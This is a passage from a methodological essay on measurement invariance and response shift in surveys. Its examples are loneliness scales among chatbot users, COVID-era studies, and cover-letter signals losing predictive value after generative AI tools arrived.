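Scalar invariance fails by both rules. Chi-square rises by roughly 160. The scalar model adds seven restrictions (eight equal intercepts, minus the one mean the researcher now estimates), and if all seven were true, chi-square would rise by more than 14.1 only 5 percent of the time. The CFI falls from about 1.00 to 0.91.

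The researcher then lets the intercepts of the two items differ between the surveys. The model fits again, both intercepts come out 0.4 lower, and the estimated change in loneliness is 0. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2015), in *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change*, give a formula that splits the change in an item's mean into three parts, with subscripts for the two periods:

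μ₂ − μ₁ = (τ₂ − τ₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁)κ₂ + λ₁κ₂.

The first part comes from the intercept, the second from the loading and the third from the construct itself. For "There is no one I can turn to", the intercept contributes −0.4, and the loading and the construct each contribute 0.

The chi-square and CFI rules can disagree. If the two items had fallen by only 0.04, the scale mean would have fallen by 0.01, which hardly matters. With 50,000 people in each survey, chi-square would again rise by about 160, but the CFI would drop by about 0.001. The CFI rule can also be too lenient. In this example, drops of up to about 0.13 on both items would pass, enough to lower the scale mean by 0.07 standard deviations. That is more than the average gap between trends on state tests and on the national assessment that made education researchers suspect score inflation.

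### Oort's labels for the changes

In 2005 the methodologist Frans Oort linked the levels of invariance to the three kinds of response shift. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021) explains his scheme with a questionnaire that cancer patients fill in before and after chemotherapy.

- If the pattern of loadings changes, Oort's scheme counts this as reconceptualization. For example, an item on relations at work starts to reflect physical health, perhaps because patients now think of work as a matter of physical ability.
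- If the size of a loading changes, it counts as reprioritization. Anxiety may become more closely tied to mental health when patients do not know whether the treatment is working.
- If an intercept changes, it counts as recalibration. Patients who have got used to nausea may report less of it at the same level of physical health.

In their 2015 paper, Verdam and colleagues tried the method on 485 patients. After treatment began, patients reported fewer limitations in bathing and dressing than their other answers on physical functioning implied, a shift of 0.51 standard deviations. They also reported more pain (0.23) and less happiness (0.16) than their answers to related items implied.

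The labels describe which parameters of the model changed, which may not show why people's answers changed. In the loneliness example, only two intercepts changed, so Oort's scheme calls the change recalibration. But the intercepts changed because people had begun to count software as "someone", which is closer to reconceptualization. They were using "sometimes" and "often" as strictly as before. A new understanding that moves everyone's answer by the same amount changes only the intercept. Statistics cannot distinguish this from a change in how people use the response options, but interviews with some respondents might.

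### Partial invariance

The researcher in the example could still make the comparison by relying on the six unchanged items, because the scale had *partial invariance*. Two teams of methodologists, in 1989 and 1998, suggested that two items with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough to compare averages. A few later studies found this insufficient, but Leitgöb and colleagues cite a detailed 2019 simulation in which partial invariance worked well under various conditions.

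Allowing for partial invariance corrects only the factor model's estimate. The raw average, which the city is more likely to publish, has still fallen by 0.10.

Finding the changed items takes judgment. The usual method is to free one loading or intercept at a time, keep whichever improves the fit most, and repeat. Verdam and colleagues (2021) warn that two choices may improve the fit equally. In their example, freeing the intercept of either "family relations" or "friendships" makes freeing the other unnecessary. The researcher then has to decide which item is more likely to have changed, for instance by considering how many patients are married. Verdam and colleagues recommend trying several orders of search and checking whether the same items keep turning up. A researcher who predicts the items in advance is in a stronger position. For example, a researcher could predict before the second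 survey that "There is no one I can turn to" is more exposed to chatbots than "People are around me but not with me".

In *Response shift after coronary revascularization*, Oreel, Nieuwkerk and colleagues (2021) tested whether such corrections are useful. They surveyed 191 heart patients before and three months after a procedure to restore blood flow, and found response shifts in both questionnaires. They expected correcting for these shifts to make the measured changes agree better with other signs of improvement, such as how limited patients felt in physical activities, but it did not. A statistically significant failure of invariance may therefore make little practical difference.

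### Ordered answers

The example treated the answers 1 to 4 as points on a continuous scale. Researchers often accept this for items with five or more answer options, but it needs more care for a loneliness item with only four.

The alternative is to assume that each answer comes from an underlying continuous variable, which *thresholds* divide into the available options. Suppose 25 percent of people answer "never" to an item, 35 percent "rarely", 30 percent "sometimes" and 10 percent "often". If the underlying variable follows a standard normal distribution, the thresholds are −0.67, 0.25 and 1.28, the points with 25, 60 and 90 percent of the distribution below them. If 40 percent later answer "never" and the distribution of the underlying variable has not changed, the lowest threshold has moved up to −0.25.

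The tests then run as before, with thresholds in place of intercepts. According to Verdam and colleagues (2015), an item needs at least four response options before its thresholds can be tested for change, and even then the test cannot identify which threshold moved.

Researchers can also use thresholds to judge whether a failed test matters. Zeldovich, Hahm and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury*, tested a 37-item questionnaire on 1,390 patients three and six months after a brain injury. When a test failed, they compared the probability of each answer with and without the failed restriction and treated differences of up to 5 percent as negligible. On this basis they concluded that the questionnaire showed no response shift. The rise from 25 to 40 percent in the loneliness item would be well over their limit.

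### Differential item functioning

Education researchers usually test for invariance one item at a time. An item shows *differential item functioning* if people with the same level of the construct answer it differently depending on their group or the period. In one common method, which needs no factor model, the researcher matches people from different groups or periods on their other answers and compares how they respond to the item.

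For instance, among people whose answers to the other loneliness items average about 2, 30 out of 100 might answer "sometimes" or "often" to the item about having no one to turn to before the chatbots, and 15 out of 100 afterwards. The odds fall from 30/70 = 0.43 to 15/85 = 0.18, so they were 2.4 times as high before. The researcher repeats this at other levels of loneliness and combines the results. If the ratio is similar at all levels, the differential functioning is *uniform*, which corresponds roughly to a changed intercept. If the ratio varies, perhaps because only very lonely people count the chatbot as someone to turn to, it is *nonuniform* and corresponds to a changed loading.

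Matching people on their total scores can go wrong if the totals include items that have changed. In the example, people with a given total in the second survey are lonelier than people with the same total in the first, because two of their answers are artificially low. The six unchanged items would then seem to have shifted upward.

A factor model can test for the same thing by adding a direct effect of the period:

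x = τ + λη + βg + ε,

where g is 0 in the first survey and 1 in the second. The period can also change η, and β is whatever difference remains at the same level of η. In the example, β is −0.4 for two items and 0 for the rest. Leitgöb and colleagues note that this method works with smaller samples than fitting a separate model to each group. But its standard version assumes equal loadings, so it cannot detect nonuniform differences.

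### Approximate invariance

Exact equality is a strict requirement when comparing dozens of countries or years, and full invariance rarely holds in surveys. Newer methods allow some differences.

One of them, from Bayesian statistics, assumes that differences are probably small instead of exactly zero. A researcher might assume that differences between loadings or intercepts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.01, so that about 95 percent of them lie within ±0.2. The method suits cases with many small differences that cancel out. A large difference, such as the 0.4 in the example, causes problems because the method pulls the changed item toward the average and distorts the estimates for the unchanged items.

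Another method, *alignment*, starts from the configural model and chooses the averages and variances of the construct that minimize non-invariance. It measures non-invariance by adding up approximately the square roots of the differences, which favors a few large differences over many small ones. In the example, if loneliness has not changed, there are two differences of 0.4, and their square roots sum to 1.26. If loneliness has fallen by 0.20, there are eight smaller differences, and the sum is 2.89. Alignment therefore correctly finds no change. Adding up squares would have favored the wrong answer, because the sum is 0.25 if loneliness has fallen and 0.32 if it has not changed.

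Leitgöb and colleagues, who include the inventors of alignment, expect the method to work if fewer than about 20 percent of the loadings and intercepts differ. It can work when as many as half differ. Its success depends on whether the true description of the data is also the simplest, because alignment will produce a simpler one if it exists.

### Shifts that the tests cannot detect

There is always a simpler description if every intercept shifts in proportion to its loading. Suppose each intercept changes by cλ, where c is the same for all items. Then

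x = (τ + cλ) + λη + ε = τ + λ(η + c) + ε.

The right-hand side is exactly the model we would have if the intercepts had stayed the same and everyone's loneliness had changed by c. No amount of data on these items would let us distinguish the two cases.

In the example, let c be −0.22. The four items with a loading of 0.6 fall by 0.13 and the other four by 0.07. The scale mean falls by 0.10, as before, and real loneliness is again unchanged. But now the scalar model fits perfectly, and the researcher reports that average loneliness has fallen by 0.22 standard deviations. Alignment gives the same result.

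Such a shift could easily happen. If getting used to constant company changes what people would call being lonely, the items most closely tied to loneliness should shift the most. The tests are therefore good at detecting a change in how people read two items but poor at detecting a change in how they think about the whole subject. Similarly, if all the loadings grow by the same factor, people will appear to differ more than before in how lonely they are.

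A shift can mislead even if it doesn't affect every item. The factor-model method assumes that response shift affects only a minority of items, according to *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021). If six of the eight items shift in proportion to their loadings, the simplest way to make the model fit is to free the parameters of the other two. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that those two items had shifted and the other six had not. Verdam and colleagues (2015) stressed that recalibration in these models is always relative to the other items. Separating a real change from a general shift requires information from outside the scale, such as a reference item whose meaning is known to be fixed.

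The problem is worse for single-item measures, which AI companies often use, such as thumbs-up votes and questions like "How satisfied are you, from 0 to 10?" With one item, the change in the mean is Δτ + λΔκ, and a researcher can't separate the two terms. If average satisfaction rises from 7.0 to 7.5, users may be more satisfied, or they may be equally satisfied but rate more generously. They could even be less satisfied, if more generous rating adds 1.5 points to the average while lower satisfaction removes 1.0. A second item helps only a little, because a researcher can then see that the two items have diverged but not which one has shifted.

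Passing all the tests also does not make a scale valid. Eight questions about how much people enjoy conversation might be perfectly invariant and still be a poor measure of loneliness. Deleting the items that fail can make a scale worse. Without "There is no one I can turn to" and "I lack companionship", the example scale would pass, but it would no longer cover whether people have someone to rely on, which may be the part of loneliness they care about most.

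### The dispute over strictness

The political scientist Christian Welzel thinks researchers take these tests too seriously. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015), he and Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey, proposed judging a measure mainly by its "external linkage", meaning how well it relates to other things it should relate to. Their example was an index of "emancipative values", such as support for free choice and equal opportunities. They argued that the index can have strong links to other variables at the country level even when its items don't go together among individuals. When the methodologist Maksim Rudnev criticized this view, Welzel replied that testing for internal coherence leads scholars to reject measures with meaningful and powerful external links (published by Rudnev as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, 2016).

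*Non-invariance* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) adds a mathematical argument that invariance tests can fail even when groups understand the questions in the same way. When a group's average is close to either end of the answer scale, its answers cannot vary much. On a scale from 1 to 4, the largest possible variance for a group with mean m is (m − 1)(4 − m), which is 2.25 at a mean of 2.5 but only 0.56 at a mean of 1.2. With so little variance, the items' covariances and loadings shrink too, and the tests fail. The paper concludes that non-invariance is "inconclusive" about differences in understanding and "inconsequential" for a measure's links to other variables.

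If chatbots cured most loneliness, nearly everyone would answer "never" to nearly every item, and those uniform answers might cause the metric test to fail.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that factor models for ordered answers, like the threshold model above, can recover strong correlations even when averages are close to the end of a scale. In a factor model, the construct causes the answers, so the items should correlate. Welzel and colleagues instead treat their values index as *formative*, which means that the items make up the construct, much as the prices of bread and rent make up a price index without having to rise together. Meuleman and colleagues found too little theory behind this choice. Their most important objection was that comparing external links already assumes comparable scores.

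Poortinga and co-authors took a middle position in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. They agreed that invariance tests can mislead when the data violate the tests' assumptions, but showed with simulations and survey data that a biased measure can still have the expected correlations. Welzel maintained his position in *Against the Mainstream*, where he and two colleagues offered a proof and an empirical illustration that differences between group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance by arithmetic alone.

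The arithmetic is a good reason to look at how answers are distributed, and to use a model for ordered answers, before concluding from a failed test that people understand a question differently. But correlations with external variables are a poor check on whether an average can be compared over time. In the worked example, everyone's answers to two items fell by the same amount. This doesn't change any correlation within the second survey, so the scale would pass Welzel's test even though its mean was wrong by 0.2 standard deviations.

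If only chatbot users start to interpret the items differently, checking the scale against other variables can make the problem worse. Suppose half the people in the second survey use a chatbot and are just as lonely as the rest, but score 0.10 lower because they count the chatbot as "someone" when they answer. Chatbot use and loneliness scores would then have a correlation of about −0.10. A researcher who expected chatbots to relieve loneliness would take this correlation as evidence that the scale works.

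## Loneliness and wellbeing scales in the pandemic and among chatbot users

The COVID-19 lockdowns changed daily life for whole countries within days. Some researchers had questionnaire answers from before the pandemic, so they could survey the same people again and compare how each item worked. Chatbots have spread more gradually, and the people who use them for company differ from those who don't. The lockdowns therefore show more clearly how a sudden change in social conditions can affect a scale.

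### A fall in loneliness scores during lockdown

Bartrés-Faz, Macià and colleagues (2021), in *The paradoxical effect of COVID-19 outbreak on loneliness*, followed 1,604 adults in Spain, with an average age of 56. Participants completed the three-item loneliness scale two years and one year before the national stay-at-home order, and again about ten days after the order began. The items ask how often someone lacks company, feels excluded and feels isolated from others. Each answer scores from 1 ("hardly ever") to 3 ("often"), so totals range from 3 to 9.

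The average total score was 3.73 in both earlier years and 3.52 in lockdown. This difference is equivalent to one person in five lowering one answer by one step. Most of the drop came from the item on feeling excluded. Even the 169 people who spent the lockdown alone felt less excluded, although their answers about isolation did not change.

Bartrés-Faz and colleagues think people felt more included. Every evening at eight, thousands of Spaniards applauded health workers from their windows and balconies, and the government promised in its slogan that the country would stop the virus united. The researchers conclude that feelings of belonging can improve without more physical contact. They also mention a second explanation, that everybody else was in the same situation.

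The second explanation is a change of comparison group. People judge whether they are excluded partly by what others are doing without them. A woman whose neighbors never invite her to dinner has less reason to feel excluded when the neighbors can't invite anyone, but she is no closer to them than before. The results for people who lived alone fit this explanation slightly better, since a new sense of solidarity should also have made them feel less isolated. But the study can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict a fall on the exclusion item.

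If people score lower on loneliness because the people they compare themselves with have changed, whether the score is wrong depends on how loneliness is defined. Bartrés-Faz and colleagues define it as the feeling that one's social connections fall short of what one wants in quantity or quality. By that definition, someone who wants less company because nobody else has any really is less lonely. But the same score would mislead a city that wants to know how many residents have someone to rely on.

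The items also became less closely related. Researchers often measure this with *Cronbach's alpha*, which is higher when the items of a scale rise and fall together. For three items with similar variances,

alpha = 3r / (1 + 2r),

where r is the average correlation between items. Alpha fell from 0.75 to 0.63, so r fell from 0.50 to about 0.36. The exclusion item's correlation with the scale dropped from 0.62 to 0.42. A smaller loading for that item would produce this pattern, and metric invariance would then fail.

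Bartrés-Faz and colleagues did not run an invariance test, however, and alpha could have fallen because answers crowded at the low end of the scale. An average of 3.52 means that at least 48 percent of people gave the lowest answer to all three items. Correlations shrink when answers crowd at one end of a scale, as Welzel and colleagues argued about values surveys. Suppose that 25 percent of people feel isolated at least sometimes. If 20 percent feel excluded, the two yes-or-no answers can have a correlation of up to 0.87, but if only 10 percent do, the limit is 0.58. The exclusion item may have become less correlated with the others simply because fewer people felt excluded. A threshold model could check this.

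### Depression and anxiety scales on Long Island

Olino, Case and colleagues (2021) did run invariance tests in *Testing Invariance of Measures of Internalizing Symptoms*, using data on 505 adolescents and young adults from Long Island, near New York City, one of the first centers of the American epidemic. The participants had already filled in questionnaires on depression, anxiety and how badly they cope with uncertainty, and did so again between late March and mid-May 2020.

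Metric invariance held for every scale except social anxiety, where two items on shyness had changed their loadings. The results for scalar invariance, which one needs for comparing averages, varied much more:

| Scale | Drop in CFI at the scalar step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized anxiety | 0.008 | Held |
| Panic | 0.010 | Held |
| Social anxiety | 0.001 | Held apart from the two shyness items |
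| Separation anxiety | 0.019 | Held for three of eight items |
| Intolerance of uncertainty | 0.060 | Held for two of twelve items |
| Depression | 0.125 | Held for four of 27 items |

For the panic scale, one index of fit changed by 0.01, the usual limit, but a second barely changed, and Olino and colleagues accepted the scale. These results support comparing average panic and generalized anxiety before and during the pandemic. A higher average on the depression scale, however, is much weaker evidence that young people had become more depressed.

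Olino and colleagues found that 48 of the 54 thresholds on the depression scale had changed, typically to a lower level. They take this to mean that equally depressed people chose more severe answers than before, perhaps because news coverage of isolation had reduced the stigma. If so, the scores exaggerated any rise in depression.

This inference is weaker than the finding that scalar invariance failed. As the paper describes its method, the thresholds came from a model that held average depression at the same value in both periods. Such a model can represent a real rise in depression only as lower thresholds. The four items whose thresholds had not moved then served as anchors, which favors the conclusion that depression did not rise. The scalar invariance test does not have this problem, because its model let average depression change and still fitted far worse. So a general rise in depression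 cannot explain the answers by itself, but we cannot tell from the study how much of the change was real.

The lockdown also coincided with other changes. Participants were on average two years older in one sample and four years older in the other, and they had moved from filling in forms in person to answering remotely. Olino and colleagues point to earlier studies in which the same depression and anxiety questionnaires kept their invariance through adolescence, which makes age a less likely cause.

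Other upheavals have had mixed effects on scales. Olino and colleagues cite a study of 867 people in which a scale for post-traumatic stress lost its invariance between the start and the end of a military deployment. In another study, a sleep questionnaire kept its invariance among 686 spouses of people on deployment. Disruption evidently doesn't remove invariance from every scale, so each scale needs its own test.

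### Randomized trials of chatbot company

Some researchers have randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot or do something else. Random groups start out alike on average, so a later difference in their loneliness scores comes from the assignment, apart from chance and dropouts. But that difference may combine a change in loneliness with a change in how people answer the questions, and random assignment does not separate the two.

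UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial of 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. Every day for two weeks, one group talked to Sam, a chatbot designed to behave like a caring friend, a second texted with a first-year student they didn't know, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Everyone completed the UCLA scale before the trial and on day 15. Scores fell only among students who texted with a person, and 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the drop at around nine percent. Talking to Sam lowered scores no more than the journal did, although it left students in a less negative mood.

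*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* reached a similar result with Replika, a popular companion app. Of 183 people who began, 155 finished: 78 chatted with Replika and 77 played word games such as Wordle, both for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a broader measure covering friendships, family and community. After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger wish to talk to someone, but the difference was gone by day 21.

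These results bear on the worry that people will start to count a chatbot as someone. If many participants had done so, their loneliness scores should have fallen even if they were as lonely as before. Neither trial found such a fall. The simpler explanation is that the chatbots changed neither loneliness nor the way people answered, though they could also have made people lonelier while changing their answers enough to offset it. Still, two or three weeks with an assigned chatbot may be too short for anyone to count it as company, and someone who chose a companion and has talked to it for two years may answer differently.

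The Replika trial could also have missed a moderate shift. In the earlier city example, changes in two items lowered the average score by 0.2 standard deviations. With groups of 78 and 77, a simple comparison of total scores would miss a difference of that size about three times out of four. Comparing single items would work better. Answers to "There is no one I can turn to" fell by 0.4 points in the city example, about half of that item's standard deviation, and a comparison of groups this size would detect such a fall about four times out of five. The trial's data are public, so other researchers could check the items that chatbots are most likely to affect.

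The Replika trial also gives reason for caution about asking people directly whether a chatbot has helped them. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had helped their relationships and social life more, with a correlation of 0.71 by day 21. But seeing it as humanlike was not significantly related to their social health scores. Their answers about the chatbot's benefits may partly have reflected how much they liked it.

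The four-week ChatGPT trial is harder to interpret because everyone in it used a chatbot. Fang and colleagues assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study. The March 2025 version reports that voice users ended up less lonely than text users, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. The scale has eight items, so it would be enough for a third of the voice users to mark one item one step lower to produce a difference of 0.04. Another version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

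Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, even after allowing for how lonely they had been at the start. But the researchers set only a five-minute minimum, so people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk more.

Findings differ on whether chatbots change loneliness scores. A commentator quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review says a paper by De Freitas and colleagues showed that AI companions reduce loneliness as much as human interaction does. The time scale may explain some of the disagreement. Li notes in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, a thesis on the British Columbia trial, that brief conversations with chatbots have had immediate benefits, but that it was still unknown whether daily use reduces loneliness over time.

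### Year-long surveys

Surveys can follow people who chose to use a chatbot, and for much longer than most trials. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26 to 30 percent said they used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

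Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, and greater chatbot use predicted later loneliness on only one of them. The first was a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt from others. Those who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. The second was a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected also tended to turn to chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a later loss of connection.

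The difference has several possible explanations. Chatbots may leave people emotionally isolated without affecting the rest of their social lives. The broader measure was also more stable, so it may have missed small changes. If people can count a chatbot when answering it, it could also miss a loss of human contact that a question about "other people" would detect. Or chatbot users may have come to expect more from others, and so reported more isolation with the same friends. Answers to a single question aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

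In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to AI characters ranging from fictional heroes to romantic partners. About a year later, they reached 439 of these users again, including 108 who had stopped using chatbots. They measured wellbeing on a scale from 1 to 7 with six items, including "I feel lonely" and "There are people who give me support and encouragement".

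People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later (a standardized coefficient of 0.42), and heavier use at that point was associated with slightly lower wellbeing (−0.08). Early use had no significant direct association with wellbeing a year later, and its indirect association through later use, the product of the two coefficients, was about −0.03. Heavier users also spent less time with people in person, which accounted for part of the link. But Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so people who already felt worse may have withdrawn from others and turned to chatbots.

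The averages for single items changed by different amounts. "I feel a sense of belonging in my community" fell from 4.50 to 3.82, while "I feel bad most of the time", scored so that higher is better, fell from 4.57 to 4.54. The first averages cover all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned, and people with low wellbeing were more likely to return. The uneven changes could therefore reflect who returned. A proper test would compare the same 439 people at both times, and uneven changes in that group would be a reason to suspect that some items had changed in meaning.

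Cronbach's alpha rose only from 0.88 to 0.89 in this study. This is weak evidence that the items kept their meaning, because uniform drops like those in the city example leave alpha unchanged.

### Which loneliness items a chatbot could change

Many users describe chatbots as company. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Only 11.8 percent chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51 percent used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. Someone who calls a chatbot her companion could reasonably disagree with the statement "I lack companionship".

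The twenty statements in the Replika trial differ in how much room they leave for such an answer. The grouping below follows their wording, and some statements could arguably go elsewhere:

| Could a chatbot count? | What the statements are about |
|---|---|
| Yes (ten statements) | Having nobody to talk to or turn to; lacking companionship; not being understood, known well or close to anyone; feeling completely alone or starved for company; finding it unbearable to be alone; being unhappy about doing things alone |
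| Probably not (six) | Waiting for people to call or write; having people around but not "with me"; feeling isolated from others or shut out by them; not sharing interests with those around; being unable to communicate with them |
| Unclear (four) | Having superficial relationships; finding it hard to make friends; feeling left out; being unhappy about being withdrawn |

The three-item scale from the Spanish study is mixed in the same way. A chatbot could count as company, but it probably could not stop other people from excluding someone.

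This grouping would let a researcher write down predictions before collecting data. If loneliness really falls, answers should improve in all three groups. If respondents just count the chatbot when they answer, only answers to the first ten statements should improve, and perhaps a few of the unclear ones. If chatbots raise people's expectations of each other, answers to the six statements about people should get worse.

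The reports on these trials and surveys don't provide such a test. The Replika trial checked only Cronbach's alpha. Zhang and colleagues report alpha for both of their surveys but no invariance test, and they had no comparison group of people who had never used a chatbot. Fang and colleagues describe no invariance test in their main text, and neither Hedrih's article on the Folk and Dunn survey nor UBC Psychology's account of its trial mentions one. These studies therefore offer only indirect evidence that people count chatbots when they fill in a loneliness scale.

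Fang and colleagues did adapt a scale of emotional dependence on people to refer to a chatbot, so that participants would know which relationship the questions were about. They did not clarify the loneliness items in this way. A researcher could ask a randomly chosen group of participants to think only of human beings when answering those items. If this instruction raised loneliness scores among chatbot users but not among nonusers, some users must have been counting the chatbot when they answered the usual wording.

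Even a clear result on the items would not show whether people felt different or had only changed how they read the statements. Suppose a widower talks every night to a chatbot that remembers his wife's name and asks about her. He may feel better understood than he did a year ago, although nobody calls him more often. His answer would improve on the statement about being understood but not on the one about waiting for people to call. A man who felt no better but had decided that software counts as somebody would give the same answers, and an invariance test would flag the item in both cases. The Replika researchers interviewed every participant at the start and asked those who finished about their relationships again on day 21. Researchers could use similar interviews to ask whom people had in mind when they marked each answer and whether they felt any different.

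## Checking whether an indicator still predicts outside outcomes

Interviews and invariance tests examine how people answer a questionnaire. A researcher can also check whether scores still predict a *criterion*, an outside outcome that the construct should affect. Lonely people presumably call helplines more often than others do, so a city could ask survey respondents a year later how many calls they made and check whether a given loneliness score still predicts the same number of calls as it did before chatbots. A measure has *prediction invariance* if the regression of the criterion on the score is the same in both periods. This test doesn't require a factor model, so it also works for single ratings and for indicators other than questionnaires, such as cover letters or counts of code changes.

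### The regression

The researcher combines the data from both periods and fits

C = a + bX + cT + d(X × T) + e,

where C is the criterion, X is the score, T is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and e covers everything else. Before the change, the regression line has intercept a and slope b. Afterwards it has intercept a + c and slope b + d. Prediction invariance means that c and d are both zero.

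If each extra point of loneliness used to go with 2 more calls a year and now goes with only 0.5, d is −1.5 and the score has become a poorer guide to who will call. The intercept can reveal a different problem. In the earlier city example, residents began to count chatbots as someone to turn to, and the average score fell by 0.10 although nobody was less lonely. People with a given score were then lonelier than people with the same score had been before. At 2 calls per point, they would make 0.2 more calls a year, so c would be 0.2 and d would be 0. Correlations would not show this shift, but the intercept would, even if all eight items had shifted in proportion to their loadings, which invariance tests cannot detect.

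The test needs a lot of data. If the number of calls has a standard deviation of 3 and the city surveys 500 people each time, the researcher will miss an intercept change of 0.2 about four times out of five. To detect that a slope has halved, she needs about eight times as many people in each period as she needed to detect the slope itself. She also needs the score and the criterion for the same people, recorded the same way in both periods, so someone must have started recording the criterion before AI changed the environment.

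The hardest requirement is that the criterion, here helpline calls, must keep the same relationship to loneliness. The number of calls may change because loneliness does, but equally lonely people must be as likely to call as they were before. If lonely people now confide in a chatbot at night instead of phoning, the regression slope falls even though the loneliness scale works as well as ever. A researcher cannot tell from the regression alone whether the indicator got worse or the criterion changed, so they need some other reason to trust the criterion.

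### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

The clearest AI examples come from hiring, science and programming. They concern signals of quality rather than wellbeing, but they show how the method works and where it can go wrong.

A tailored cover letter used to take some effort, so employers could read it as a sign that the applicant had studied the job. Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them, released a tool on April 19, 2023 that writes a tailored letter with one click. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job post, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their main outcome was a callback, meaning the employer started a private chat with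 the bidder.

Their regression has the form given above, with additional controls. For callbacks, b was 0.0366 and d was −0.0189, so the slope fell by 52 percent. Before the tool, a letter one standard deviation (0.135) more tailored was associated with a 0.49 percentage point higher chance of a callback, compared with 0.24 points afterwards. For job offers, the slope fell from 0.0034 to about zero.

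A slope can also fall because letters bunch together in a range where extra tailoring makes little difference. To check this, Cui and colleagues sorted the letters into ten bands by how tailored they were, using the same cutoffs in both periods. All nine higher bands had a smaller advantage over the lowest band than before, so bunching cannot fully explain the fall. But they cannot attribute the fall to this one tool, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier and every employer on the site faced the new conditions at once.

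Callbacks also have a weakness as a criterion, because the employers who decide on them also read the letters. The slope fell by 70 percent for letters written with the tool, but it also fell by 36 percent for the rest. Some of the rest may have been written with ChatGPT, but others came from freelancers who had presumably put in as much work as before. Employers could not see who had used the tool, and they seem to have discounted tailoring in general. They relied more on a freelancer's record instead, and the slope of callbacks on the site's reputation score rose by 22 percent. The callback results therefore show that employers changed how they used the letters. Testing whether the letters had become less informative about the freelancers requires a criterion that employers do not determine by reading letters.

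*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used such a criterion, namely whether the freelancer finished the job with a five-star rating. The study covered about 61,000 postings and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, all for coding jobs on the same site with budgets of $30 to $250. A language model graded each letter on nine questions, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job post, and the grades added up to a score from 0 to 18. Questions about customization counted double, but a letter got no credit for them if it was nearly identical to another by the same person. Galdin and Silbert also knew how long each applicant took between opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT was released, the average was about a minute and a half.

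The table compares applications from before ChatGPT's release with those submitted after March 26, 2024:

| Relation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of hiring on letter score | 0.0967 | 0.0340 |
| Cut in the bid that would help as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Slope of five-star completion on letter score | 0.0174 | −0.0001 |
| Slope of five-star completion on time spent (logarithm), with letter score and other factors held constant | 0.0502 | 0.0462 |

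Before ChatGPT, a letter scoring 3 points higher, about one standard deviation, was associated with a 5 percentage point higher probability of five-star completion. Afterwards, the association disappeared. The slopes before and after have standard errors of 0.0016 and 0.0026, so the change is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The last row helps check the criterion, five-star completion. The time an applicant spent predicted success almost as well as before, and the share of jobs completed hardly changed. If language models, which can also write code, had enabled every freelancer to earn five stars, no indicator would still predict success. Five-star completion therefore still depended on something that differed between freelancers, but the letters no longer reflected it. Before ChatGPT, a given freelancer wrote better letters when she spent more time on them, but among letters written with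 the site's tool, those that took longer scored lower.

The letters lost their value because differences in their quality no longer reflected effort. Employers could still tell good letters from bad ones, and the standard deviation of the scores rose from 2.96 to 4.63.

Galdin and Silbert could observe completion only for freelancers whom employers had hired. An employer who hires someone with a poor letter probably has another reason to trust that person, which makes letter quality look less predictive of completion than it is. This bias should have been greatest when employers relied most on letters, so it would have weakened the earlier link more than the later one and cannot easily explain the fall. A language model might also score letters written by another language model too highly. But Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by comparing words, and they too found a large drop in how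 well it predicted outcomes.

Losing an indicator like this can make hiring decisions worse. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without informative letters, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

### Complex prose in scientific papers

In the cover-letter studies, a good signal faded, but a slope can also change sign. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before a journal has accepted them) from three large archives. They measured the writing's complexity by the length of its sentences and words. Their criterion was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

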